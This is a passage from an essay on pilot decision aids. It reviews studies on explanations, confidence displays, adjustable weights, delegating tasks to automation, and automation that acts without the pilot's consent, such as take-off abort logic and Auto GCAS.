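NASA's largest study of the planner also could not show whether explanations help pilots judge its advice. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015) collected questionnaires from 35 airline pilots who acted as ground operators for an aircraft with one pilot on board. The pilots had to settle on the planner's top recommendation, whatever they thought of it, and the paper describes no deliberately wrong advice. They looked at one or more other runways or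 airports in over 80 per cent of cases. Many looked at only one alternative, which Dao and colleagues interpret as a sign of reasonable trust, but the pilots had little reason to look at more when they had to accept the top recommendation anyway.

In 27 per cent of trials, pilots did not report understanding why the planner had made its choice, even though the display gave reasons. One complained that the planner "didn't tell me why it didn't take the closest airport". That pilot already had an airport in mind and wanted to know how the recommended one compared. An explanation such as "Airport A is closer, but its crosswind is over the limit" makes that comparison, whereas a list of the recommended airport's merits does not.

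### Eighteen pilots in an Airbus simulator

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an aid that monitors conditions along the route and at the destination. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) reports a test of a prototype with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320-family cockpit simulator. Nine pilots could open extra pages that gave the source of each message, the system's confidence in it and details of each airport. The other nine saw the same messages and airport ratings but could not open those pages.

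Each pilot flew two scenarios. In one, a flight from Dublin to Munich, the crosswind at Munich rose above the company's limit. In the other, a flight from Madrid, snow threatened to close both of Munich's runways. After each flight, the pilots filled in several questionnaires about trust.

The two groups' scores were almost the same. On one general question about trust, both groups scored 3.67 out of 5 after the first flight and 3.78 after the second. The groups differed reliably only when Ternus asked pilots whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second flight, pilots with the extra pages averaged 3.78 and the others 2.67. With so many questions, chance could easily produce one such difference.

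Some pilots in the explanation group forgot that they could tap a message to see the details until someone reminded them. The experiment therefore partly compared pilots who had no explanation with pilots who had one they didn't read. Hiding the details behind a tap keeps the screen simple, which the pilots liked, but a busy crew may never open them.

In interviews, the pilots said that explanations increased their trust, and they valued the data source most. Several wanted to click through to the original report or see how old it was. This information helps a pilot check a message without making the message more persuasive.

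The study can't show whether the extra pages helped anyone judge advice. The AI did not exist yet, so Ternus wrote the messages by hand, with help from two pilots and an aerospace engineer, and the thesis describes no planted errors. The trust scores therefore can't be compared with the AI's actual reliability.

The question is still open. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tried an AI assistant in a simulator for a European project called JARVIS. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, one aim was to find out how much information pilots need to trust it sufficiently. A study with that aim should also measure how much information they need to reject a bad recommendation.

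### How sure is the aid, and of what?

The best evidence that showing more information improves pilots' decisions comes from a study of a confidence display. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that detected icing and advised on how to handle it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence level change as the situation developed.

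Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A trust score doesn't measure whether pilots change their response in this way when the advice fails.

The German pilots had doubts about their confidence scale, and several said they would need experience before they could judge what it meant. That fits with the icing experiment, whose pilots had 28 approaches in which to compare the display with events, while the pilots on the Munich-bound flights had two. An airline that adds a confidence figure should probably let crews practise with it first, including on cases where the aid is confident and wrong.

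Designers also have to make clear what the figure refers to. NASA's "55% chance" was the chance of landing at the first attempt. It wasn't the probability that the planner had found the best airport, and it didn't imply a 45% chance of crashing, since a failed attempt could mean climbing away and trying again. Ho and colleagues had to explain the point about crashing to their pilots during training.

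The difference may explain why pilots seemed to believe a low number yet kept looking for another airport as if they doubted the planner's choice, which puzzled Sadler and colleagues. A low number is a good reason to look, because it doesn't show whether another airport is better. If the planner had displayed "55% here, 41% at the next best airport", a pilot who trusted its figures would have known without searching.

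### Changing the weights

Adjustable criteria let pilots test an aid's advice by changing the criteria and seeing how the ranking changes, rather than only reading an explanation. All 18 pilots in the German study wanted to sort the airports or change the list using their own criteria. Dao and colleagues expected operators to find NASA's planner easier to understand once they could enter their own limits and weights. That is plausible, but pilots can know what they entered and still not know how much it affected the result.

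Take the sick passenger for whom NASA's planner ranked Cheyenne, with its nearby trauma centre, above Denver, which was closer. Suppose that only two criteria matter, arrival time and hospital care, and that Denver scores 0.9 for time and 0.4 for care, while Cheyenne scores 0.6 and 0.9. If hospital care has weight h and time has the rest, the totals are:

Denver: 0.9(1 − h) + 0.4h = 0.9 − 0.5h

Cheyenne: 0.6(1 − h) + 0.9h = 0.6 + 0.3h

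Cheyenne ranks first whenever h, the weight given to care, is above 0.375. A captain who thinks care deserves between half and three-quarters of the weight can therefore accept Cheyenne without choosing an exact figure. For a captain who would put it between 0.3 and 0.45, the recommendation changes within that range, so the aid can't decide the matter and the captain should look more closely at the patient's condition. Pilots can use the control this way to test whether the advice stays the same across all the weights they consider reasonable.

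Pilots can also use the same control to get whatever answer they wanted. A captain who prefers Denver can lower h from 0.5 to 0.35, see Denver move into first place and stop adjusting, though nothing about the hospitals or the flight has changed. Moving a favourite to the top this way is weak evidence that it is the best choice, because in a weighted sum any airport that scores best on even one criterion will come first if the pilot gives that criterion enough weight.

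A pilot who adjusts the weights to try to put a favourite airport first learns much more from failing than from succeeding. If another airport beats the favourite on every criterion, no set of weights will put the favourite first.

The pilot's reason for changing a weight helps show which of these is happening. If a doctor on board reports that the patient needs basic treatment quickly and not a specialist, lowering the weight on hospital care makes the aid's ranking reflect the patient's needs. If the captain's real reason is that the airline has a relief crew in Denver, the honest change is to add relief crews as a criterion and see whether they outweigh hospital care. The display could keep the original ranking on the screen, with a note such as "Denver leads only if hospital care counts for less than 37.5 per cent".

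In interviews with Ternus, pilots liked the idea of the aid as a third opinion in the cockpit. But its advice isn't a separate opinion if the crew have adjusted the aid to agree with their own.

Changing weights also takes time, and in an emergency there may be none. Storath and colleagues showed pilots a prototype that ranked diversions by criteria the pilot had set beforehand. The pilots refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust a system, and wanted a guarantee that it was trustworthy. No designer can guarantee that in every case, but setting the weights before departure or during the cruise moves some of the work to a quieter time. The pilot also then chooses the weights before favouring a particular airport.

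Alternatively, the aid could change the weights itself. DLR describes an assistant called Hawkeye that adjusts its criteria to the situation. This saves the crew effort, but the ranking may change even though no airport has become better or worse. The crew would need to see which weight had changed and why.

### Readable rules and fluent answers

An explanation helps pilots check advice only if it gives the aid's real reason. One way to ensure this is to build the aid from rules that a person can read. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, compared two such systems with a neural network. They surveyed 46 people, who ranked three airports in each of 12 situations, and expanded the survey data to 7,140 artificial cases.

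A system with simple limits, such as "if the crosswind is below this and the spare runway is above that, choose this airport", matched the expected choice 78 per cent of the time. The neural network matched it 82 per cent of the time, and a system with more flexible rules 86 per cent. But the flexible rules describe curved regions across many variables at once, and Quintero Guzman and colleagues admit that they are difficult to interpret. Using rules that a pilot can read in seconds would therefore lower agreement by about eight percentage points. That might be worthwhile, since simple limits also let the pilot see what would change the answer. No pilots used the rules in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the rules would help them catch more errors. The percentages measure agreement with choices extrapolated from the survey, which may not always be the safest ones.

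Language models can answer a pilot's questions in ordinary sentences, but a fluent answer may not match the manual it supposedly draws on. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested two assistants with 23 pilots in a simulated light aircraft. One was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to aircraft manuals and other flying material, which answered when the pilot asked. The other, LISA, compared the state of the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

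The flights recreated conditions that led to real accidents, with a heavy aircraft taking off from a hot mountain airport. In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power, and the right decision was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the language model did so, compared with 80 per cent of those with LISA. In the second scenario, 36 per cent of pilots with the language model climbed to safety, compared with all of those with LISA.

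Nine of the 11 pilots with the language model didn't use it on the second flight. The other two asked about the flaps, and it gave them the wrong setting. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly lowered, but this aircraft needed them up in those conditions. The answer matched what the pilots already believed, removed any doubt they had, and contributed to both crashes.

The study did not compare explanations and warnings on equal terms. Arnold and colleagues built LISA from accident records, and it gave advice without being asked, so its success may owe more to preparation and timing than to brevity. No group flew without an assistant. Most of the volunteers were private pilots. Newer language models may well give correct advice about flaps.

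Still, the pilots in both crashes checked a decision with the assistant before acting on it, as a designer would want, but its answer contained the same mistake. The correct setting was in the aircraft's 419-page handbook. If the assistant had displayed the relevant passage next to its answer, as the German pilots wanted for their weather messages, either pilot might have noticed the difference.

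## What can a pilot delegate, and on what terms?

A moving storm may force four changes of route in half an hour, and a crew that approves each one has to read, check and load four new routes. They could instead tell the aid once what they want and let it adjust the route until the storm is behind them. But they would be agreeing to routes that haven't been worked out yet, so the instruction has to include whatever they would have checked in each one.

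### The parts of an instruction

Research on delegating to machines borrows from the way people manage other people. *Delegation Architectures*, Miller's paper on controlling unmanned military vehicles, lists five ways to direct a subordinate. A supervisor can set a goal, give a full or partial plan, name things to avoid, name things that must happen, or state priorities for choosing between outcomes. With any of the first four, the subordinate has to report back if it can't comply. The supervisor remains responsible for the result.

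In a cockpit, a usable instruction has five parts: the goal, the methods the aid may use, the limits, the conditions for reporting back, and how the delegation ends. Suppose a captain says, "Keep us clear of the storm, stay above this fuel, ask before changing destination." The controller has already cleared the flight to deviate up to 30 nautical miles left of its route. The captain's sentence sounds complete, but it leaves a good deal out:

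| Part | What the captain said | What the aid still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep clear of the storm | A distance, such as 20 miles from its edge |
| Permitted methods | Nothing | Turns only, with no change of height |
| Limits | Stay above this fuel | 3,200 kilograms on arrival, and no more than 30 miles left of the route |
| Reporting back | Ask before changing destination | Ask if no route meets all the limits; report each turn |
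| Ending | Nothing | At a named point beyond the storm, or when either pilot takes over |

The 30-mile limit is the controller's, and the captain can't give the aid more freedom than the clearance gives the flight.

With these details settled, the crew can tell which later changes need their consent. Suppose that the aircraft is due to arrive with 3,600 kilograms of fuel and burns 40 kilograms a minute:

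| What happens next | Does the aid need consent? |
|---|---|
| The storm spreads. A path 12 miles left of the route adds four minutes and leaves 3,440 kilograms. | No. It turns and reports the change. |
| The storm spreads again. A path 22 miles left adds four more minutes and leaves 3,280. | No. |
| A third change, to 28 miles left, would add another four minutes and leave 3,120. | Yes, because this is below the fuel limit. |
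| The only clear path is 35 miles left. | Yes, and the crew need a new clearance. |
| Climbing 4,000 feet would take the aircraft over the storm. | Yes, because the captain permitted only turns. The climb also needs a clearance. |
| The destination closes. | Yes. The aid may rank other airports but not head for one. |
| The weather data stop updating. | The aid can no longer tell what is clear, so it must hand the task back. |

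Each of the first three changes adds only four minutes. If the captain had limited the length of each detour instead of the total fuel, the aid could have kept adding four-minute detours until the flight ran short of fuel, without breaking its instructions.

The third change also requires a decision that the captain has not delegated. The captain could pass 15 miles from the storm, which might save enough fuel, or accept arriving with 3,100 kilograms of fuel. The aid can calculate both options, but it has no instruction about which limit to relax.

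### Calling a play

Dictating all of this in bumpy air would take a pilot longer than approving a route. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed a shortcut modelled on a sports team's playbook. When a coach calls a named play, the players already know roughly what to do and work out the details themselves. For a machine to work this way, it and the operator need a shared model of the task, broken down into smaller and smaller steps.

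Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator selects a play such as "Airfield Denial", which the software requires to include flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator must also add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" to have the software fill in the rest, or open any step and specify it, for example by choosing whether the aircraft fly in formation. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The software reports when a plan is impossible, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's range.

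The prototype was for planning before take-off. Calling a play in flight is harder, because the software has to recognise which steps the aircraft has already completed.

An airline could give its crews a play called "weather deviation", with 20 miles of separation, turns only and the company's usual fuel limit already filled in. The captain would then change only the settings that needed to differ that day. But a crew may forget the standard settings, so the display should show them whenever someone calls the play.

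In most playbook experiments, people have supervised several robots or drones. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people play capture-the-flag with up to eight simulated robots. Plays raised the success rate and shortened the missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. Flexible interfaces worked better than restricted ones with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

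*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) tested plays on six pairs of young men who played a lot of video games, none of whom was a pilot. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones, which they used to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones and attack any that acquired a gun. They also had to answer chat messages.

| | Manual control | With plays |
|---|---|---|
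| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 66% |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 66% |
| Time to attack a target in the city | 65 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 55% |

According to the report's summary, performance was best with plays, but the difference in overall score between plays and manual control was not statistically reliable. Plays also did not reduce participants' reported workload. They helped with some tasks, but participants answered fewer messages when using them.

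Evidence from pilots is thinner. Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa had 20 pilots evaluate a playbook for flying an airliner alone with an automated teammate, and they preferred it. That is encouraging, but the helicopter pilots who tested an advisory display also preferred it, even though it led them to worse solutions.

### The American associates

A pilot who calls a play has to say what they want. From the 1980s, designers of military assistants also tried to have the computer infer this from the pilot's actions.

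The US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA began the Pilot's Associate programme in 1985 to help pilots make decisions. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe two subsystems that assessed the situation, two that made plans and one that handled interaction with the pilot. Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, recall audiences in 1987 asking whether the pilot would always be in charge, and why a pilot was needed at all. At a workshop in 1994, aircrew accepted the idea of an electronic crew member so long as it caused no surprises and they remained in command.

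The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme for attack and scout helicopters, gave crews a way to set those terms before take-off. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, uses the example of a spot report, a short message about an enemy sighting. The crew could authorise any of three arrangements:

- The co-pilot writes and sends the report.
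- The computer prepares it and the co-pilot approves it.
- The computer sends it without approval.

The crew could also say which arrangement they preferred. During the mission, the computer was to choose among the authorised ones, weighing that preference against benefits such as a lower workload. The crew gave their authorisation once, and it applied whenever the task came up. If they authorised both the second and third arrangements, a report could go out before they had seen it, even if they strongly preferred the second. To be sure of seeing every report first, they had to leave the third unauthorised.

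The computer inferred what the crew were trying to do by comparing their actions with the mission plan. If a pilot started evasive turns, moved the weapons and made certain radio calls, the computer could infer that the helicopter had met a threat, even when the sensors had detected nothing. It would then replace navigation symbols on the map with information about threats. Each pilot had four small buttons that showed the computer's estimates of the mission phase and of the most important task for the pilot, the co-pilot and the computer itself. The pilot could correct a wrong estimate by pressing its button.

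Eight pilots in four crews tested the associate in a simulator in early 1998. Their average workload rating was 46 out of 100 with the associate and 57 with the same advanced equipment but no associate. They reported that the computer frequently detected when they were reacting to a threat, and that it did so falsely somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then". They could switch off any of its display functions, but all eight left them all on during the full missions.

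Those are good results for an assistant that combines data, suggests plans and rearranges displays, but they aren't evidence for delegation. Time and money were short, so the simulation left out the part of the system that shared tasks between crew and computer, and the computer inferred the crew's intent for only one task, which was reacting to an unexpected threat. The tests didn't show how a crew would react if the computer sent a report that they had expected to see before it went out.

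### CASSY and CAMA

Researchers at the German armed forces' university in Munich developed the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), and then the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA) for military transport. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports successful trials of CASSY in a research aircraft. According to a CAA report, these trials showed that CASSY was feasible, provided that reliable voice recognition and a data link to controllers became available.

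CAMA predicts what the pilot ought to do from handbooks, air traffic rules and a model of that pilot's habits. Lenz and Onken (2000) explain in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* that it classifies any departure from this prediction as either an error or a deliberate change. It warns the pilot of an error and proposes a correction, but it responds to a deliberate change by revising its own plan to match, so the pilot doesn't have to explain.

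Suppose a captain turns ten miles north to avoid a cloud that the system hasn't detected. If CAMA treats the turn as an error, the captain gets an unnecessary warning. It is more serious if the captain sets the wrong heading and CAMA treats it as deliberate, because CAMA then revises the plan to fit that heading and the crew get no warning. A short message such as "New route assumed, north of cloud" would give them a chance to notice the error, much as the buttons did in the American helicopter.

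When CAMA inferred what a pilot wanted, it changed only its own plan, which limited the harm from a wrong guess. Pilots could accept, modify or reject the routes it generated, and in the simulator it moved the controls only when a pilot asked. This limit is sensible because a guess about the pilot's wishes is good enough for recalculating fuel, but turning the aircraft should require an instruction.

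In 1997 and 1998, ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew a simulated mission three times with CAMA, facing changing missile sites and a late change of destination. They said that CAMA increased safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. The researchers tested it successfully in flight in March 2000. Lenz and Onken describe no comparison flights without CAMA, so although the pilots liked working with it, the simulator results don't show how much it improved their flying.

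### Stating priorities

In 2024, airline pilots tried a different kind of instruction, a statement of priorities, which is the last of Miller's five methods. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues describe a mock-up they built of a rerouting assistant. The pilot states their intentions for the new route by choosing a position on a triangle, which ranks passenger comfort, airline profit and "pilot cognitive comfort".

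Six airline pilots, with about 9,000 flying hours each on average, worked through a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. They compared three forms of assistance, based on EASA's categories:

| Form | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Three routes, all chosen to suit the pilot's first priority |
| Cooperative | One such route for a minor threat, otherwise three |
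| Collaborative | Two routes: one spreads the sacrifice evenly over the other two priorities, and one weighs that sacrifice against the gain on the first |

Hentati and colleagues expected the collaborative form to improve decisions most, followed by the cooperative form and then decision support. The pilots instead rated decision support the most useful and the cooperative form the least, though all three scored above five out of ten. They liked having several options to compare. They decided quickly with the cooperative form, and the researchers suspect that some accepted its single route even when it wasn't the best for them. The study used only six pilots and a mock-up, so the ratings can't show which form leads to better decisions.

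All three forms loaded a route only when the pilot asked, so the pilots delegated the search and kept the decision. Even this modest delegation depends on the software applying each priority as the pilot understands it. The pilots understood passenger comfort and profit well but found "pilot cognitive comfort" hard to assess, so a pilot could rank it first without knowing how it affects the route.

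Safety was fixed at 100 per cent, shown as a grey bar on the display, and was not one of the priorities a pilot could rank. This meant, among other things, that the aircraft would land with at least the legal minimum of fuel. A captain who wants more fuel than that can't get it by ranking priorities and needs to set a fixed limit, like the 3,200 kilograms in the storm example.

### Digital co-pilots and AI agents

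European projects are testing assistants for airliners flown by one pilot for part or all of a flight. Nineteen commercial pilots tried a "teaming display" in a simulator in summer 2025 for the DARWIN project (DLR, 2025). DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports that the project's assistant also completed its first crewed flights, including simulated emergencies. In the JARVIS simulator trial that autumn, researchers tracked pilots' eyes to see how they divided their attention, according to CORDIS. This is useful to measure because a pilot flying alone has no colleague to notice when a delegated task is going wrong.

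In light aircraft, software may begin by monitoring the pilot. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) lists Merlin Pilot as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight as a future capability. A human safety pilot keeps watch while someone else flies, and takes over if necessary. Giving software that role reverses the usual delegation, in which the pilot monitors the software, and the terms must cover when the software may take over.

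Military pilots have already let AI agents fly their aircraft. In 2025, Saab and the AI company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with an AI agent that manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. A pilot writing in War on the Rocks describes standing by during live flights of another jet to override its agent if needed. The pilot thinks an agent may one day control such an aircraft from engine start to the return to base, except for choosing targets and using weapons. The pilot calls this commanding without control, and found that it differs from leading people even in simple manoeuvres.

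A software update can change how an agent behaves overnight. A captain who has flown with the same first officer for a month has a fair idea of what that person will do with a loose instruction, but an update could make the captain's experience of an agent out of date. The airline would have to tell crews what had changed before they delegated to the agent again.

### Is it worth the effort?

Supporters of delegation say that it reduces the pilot's workload without taking away control. Whether it saves any work depends partly on how many changes follow. Suppose that approving one reroute takes 90 seconds, dictating a full delegation takes two minutes, and reading the aid's report after each change takes 20 seconds:

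| Number of changes | Approving each one | Dictated delegation | Preset play (20 seconds to call) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 seconds | 140 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 2 | 180 seconds | 160 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 4 | 360 seconds | 200 seconds | 100 seconds |

Dictating the terms isn't worth the time for a single change, but a preset play saves time from the first use. This comparison uses invented times, and the experiments don't confirm the saving. Fern and colleagues found that plays made no difference to workload, and Parasuraman and colleagues found a slight increase when people could combine plays with manual control. The clearest reduction in workload came from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, but it wasn't carrying out delegated tasks when pilots tested it.

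A better argument for delegating routine changes is that the crew then has fewer requests to approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another from an AI agent stop paying attention to what they are approving. A crew that has already accepted three small turns may accept the fourth without noticing that it takes them below their fuel limit. If the aid asks only when it reaches a limit, the crew is more likely to check the request properly.

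But Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that oversight gets worse the longer people rely on automation, because they lose both their awareness of the situation and the skills they would need to step in. Their paper deals with AI agents in general, and much of its recent evidence comes from fields such as programming, but the concern is an old one in aviation and applies directly to the storm. A pilot who hasn't planned a deviation for a year will find it harder to judge whether the aid's deviation is good. Airlines could have crews plan some deviations themselves in good conditions, though this would use up some of the time that delegation saves.

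Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that people can't know everything the automation is doing and still save mental effort. The terms of the delegation can specify what they do need to know. For the storm, one line would be enough: "22 miles left of route, limit 30. Fuel on arrival 3,280, limit 3,200. Next turn in four minutes." The crew can see that they have enough fuel for only two more minutes of detour, and can start thinking about the next decision before the aid prompts them to make it.

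### Taking the task back

Delegation can reduce the total work on a flight and still make the busiest few minutes busier, because the aid is most likely to hand a task back when it has become difficult. Suppose the crew delegated routing around a storm by dictating the terms, which saved them 20 seconds. After two changes, the aid can't find a route within its limits. If the crew then need three minutes to work out where the storm is and what the aid has already tried, they have lost time overall, with the storm now close ahead.

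An early warning helps more than a fast handover. If the crew need three minutes to understand the situation and two to get a clearance, an aircraft covering eight miles a minute travels 40 miles before it can turn. An aid that alerts the crew only when it reaches a limit, 20 miles from the storm, is too late. The instruction should therefore require the aid to report when it predicts it will reach a limit, early enough for the crew to act.

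Pilots may also want a task back when the aid is working normally. Either pilot should be able to end the delegation with one action, and both displays should show that it has ended. Otherwise one pilot may think the aid is still avoiding a storm after the other has switched it off.

It is less clear whether a pilot who briefly takes the controls means to end the delegation. Suppose the captain turns right by hand to avoid hail, then re-engages the autopilot. If the aid treats the turn as a brief interruption, it may steer left again, back towards the hail. If it treats the turn as the end of the delegation and the crew don't realise this, nobody is watching the storm. The safer rule is for the aid to stop steering after any manual turn, alert the crew that it has stopped, and wait for an instruction to resume. It can keep calculating the fuel in the meantime, since the captain took back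 only the steering.

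## When may the aircraft act without the pilot's consent?

A crew that delegates a storm detour agrees in advance to the kind of turns the aid will make. A few systems take control without even that agreement, usually because there is no time to ask the pilot or the pilot may be unable to answer.

### When asking takes too long

Suppose a fighter is diving at 500 feet a second and needs 2,000 feet of height to pull out. At 3,000 feet above the ground, the pilot has two seconds before the pull-out must begin. A message that asks "Pull up?" might take three seconds to notice, read and answer, so an aircraft that waits for the answer will crash. In general:

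time left = (height − height needed to recover) / rate of descent

When the time left is shorter than the pilot's reaction time, asking for consent amounts to refusing help.

To give the pilot five seconds to answer, the aircraft would have to ask for consent at 4,500 feet. A pilot who always meant to pull out at 3,000 feet would then get the question on every dive and would soon learn to dismiss it. Asking later would leave the pilot too little time to answer.

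Pilots may also fail to call for help even when they have time. In *Adaptive Automation*, a chapter on how people and computers share control, Inagaki (2003) cites the engineer William Rouse's argument that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably manage without it. The laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people managed a task more efficiently when they chose when to switch the automation on. In others, letting the computer decide worked better when the workload could jump unexpectedly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to.

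### Who should decide during a take-off run?

Inagaki gave a precise version of the argument about time, for an engine failure during take-off. Every take-off has a decision speed, called V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. If an engine fails below V1, the crew should stop. At V1 or above, they should take off and then make an emergency landing.

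The pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each way of dividing the decision, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make it. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

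A simpler calculation with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Suppose that an automatic system stops the aircraft whenever the alert sounds. A pilot can do better by recognising a false alert and continuing, but can do worse by braking too late to stop on the runway. Let h be the chance that the pilot brakes too late, and L the loss if that happens. Let m be the chance that the alert is false, s the chance that the pilot spots this in time, and F the loss from an unnecessary stop. The automatic system is better when

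hL > msF

In the table, L is 1,000 and one alert in ten is false. F rises from 10 to 40 to 100 as the aircraft speeds up, because hard braking at high speed is itself dangerous.

| Time left before V1 | Chance pilot brakes too late (h) | Chance pilot spots a false alert (s) | Loss from late braking (hL) | Loss avoided by spotting false alerts (msF) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.01% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.8 | Pilot |
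| 4 seconds | 0.2% | 50% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 1 second | 10% | 10% | 100 | 1 | Computer |

A better display might let the pilot keep the decision for longer. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is little time. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. Wrong commands did the most harm in the icing experiment, but a pilot with one second left can't check a diagnosis either. In tests by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were still less accurate with improved displays than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

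Some airliners already withhold information from the pilots during take-off without asking them first. If an engine catches fire near V1, the fire bell may stay silent until, for example, the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The alarm is delayed because a crew that heard it might try to stop when it was no longer safe.

### When the machine misreads the situation

The obvious objection is that the computer may be wrong. Inagaki notes that a computer with authority might fail because of hardware faults, software errors or unsuitable data, and that a pilot who has to watch constantly for such failures has an extra job.

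The objection is sound, but it doesn't mean the pilot should decide, because a pilot with one second left is a poor judge however bad the machine is. If half the alerts in the last row of the table were false instead of one in ten, spotting false alerts would be worth 5, which is still far less than the 100 lost through late braking.

What changes is whether anyone should stop the aircraft at all. Suppose that continuing with an engine that really has failed, one second before V1, carries a loss of 30:

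| Share of alerts that are false | Always stop | Always continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 27 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 |

Stopping automatically is better when the alert is reliable, but when it is unreliable, the better policy is to continue every time, which requires no decision from anyone. An automated system that is often wrong about the situation should therefore not be allowed to act on its own. Requiring the pilot's consent would not make it safer, because the pilot would not have time to give it.

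Pilots also need a simple way to take control back. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya, Japan. During the approach, the pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to go around. He knew it was in go-around mode, but instead of following the procedure to cancel it, he pushed the nose down to land. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and pulled up harder, so he pushed harder. A pilot who fights the controls is plainly trying to take over, and a safe design has to treat this as an override.

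There is less risk of such a conflict when the machine only completes what the pilot is already doing. Shortly before the Boeing 757 hit high ground near Cali, a ground warning sounded and the pilots immediately tried to climb, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki says that a system that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. Such a system would act without the pilot's consent, but it would be very unlikely to misjudge what the pilot wanted.

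### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent these crashes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position, and starts a recovery "at the last instant". The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, then the pilot takes over again. The pilot can override the recovery.

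In an early version that Inagaki describes, the system first gave a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot did not respond with a strong enough manoeuvre, the computer took control. This is management by exception, level 6 on Sheridan's scale, but the pilot prevents the automatic action by solving the problem rather than by pressing a cancel button.

The delay is meant to keep the system out of the pilot's way. Air Combat Command, which provides the Air Force's combat aircraft, lists the requirement to activate only when necessary before the requirement to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a needless pull-up could spoil an attack or surprise another pilot in the formation. A pilot who had experienced several needless pull-ups would have a good reason to turn the system off.

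Waiting until the last instant also makes the system's record easier to interpret. Nobody knows what would have happened if an aid hadn't recommended a diversion, but when a recovery begins at almost the last moment it could work and the pilot hasn't reacted, the aircraft would probably have crashed otherwise. This is particularly clear for a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's later meeting with the squadron that had tested the system.

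The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of that year, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two others within four months of entering service. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be newer.

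Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, says that flying into terrain accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses but 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. These accidents are probably so deadly because a pilot who doesn't know the aircraft is about to hit the ground doesn't eject. For the same reason, these pilots are the least likely to answer a request for consent.

The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths, or about 74 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths. This estimate comes from the system's own developer, and the counts of saves leave out how often the aircraft pulled up unnecessarily, which pilots would need to know to judge the system's drawbacks. Still, a dozen aircraft saved is a strong record for a system that takes control for only a few seconds.

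Pilots can base their trust on how the system works as well as on the number of saves. If they know that it waits until the last instant to act, they have a reason to believe that a sudden pull-up is necessary even when the ground seems far away.

### Flying the TCAS manoeuvre

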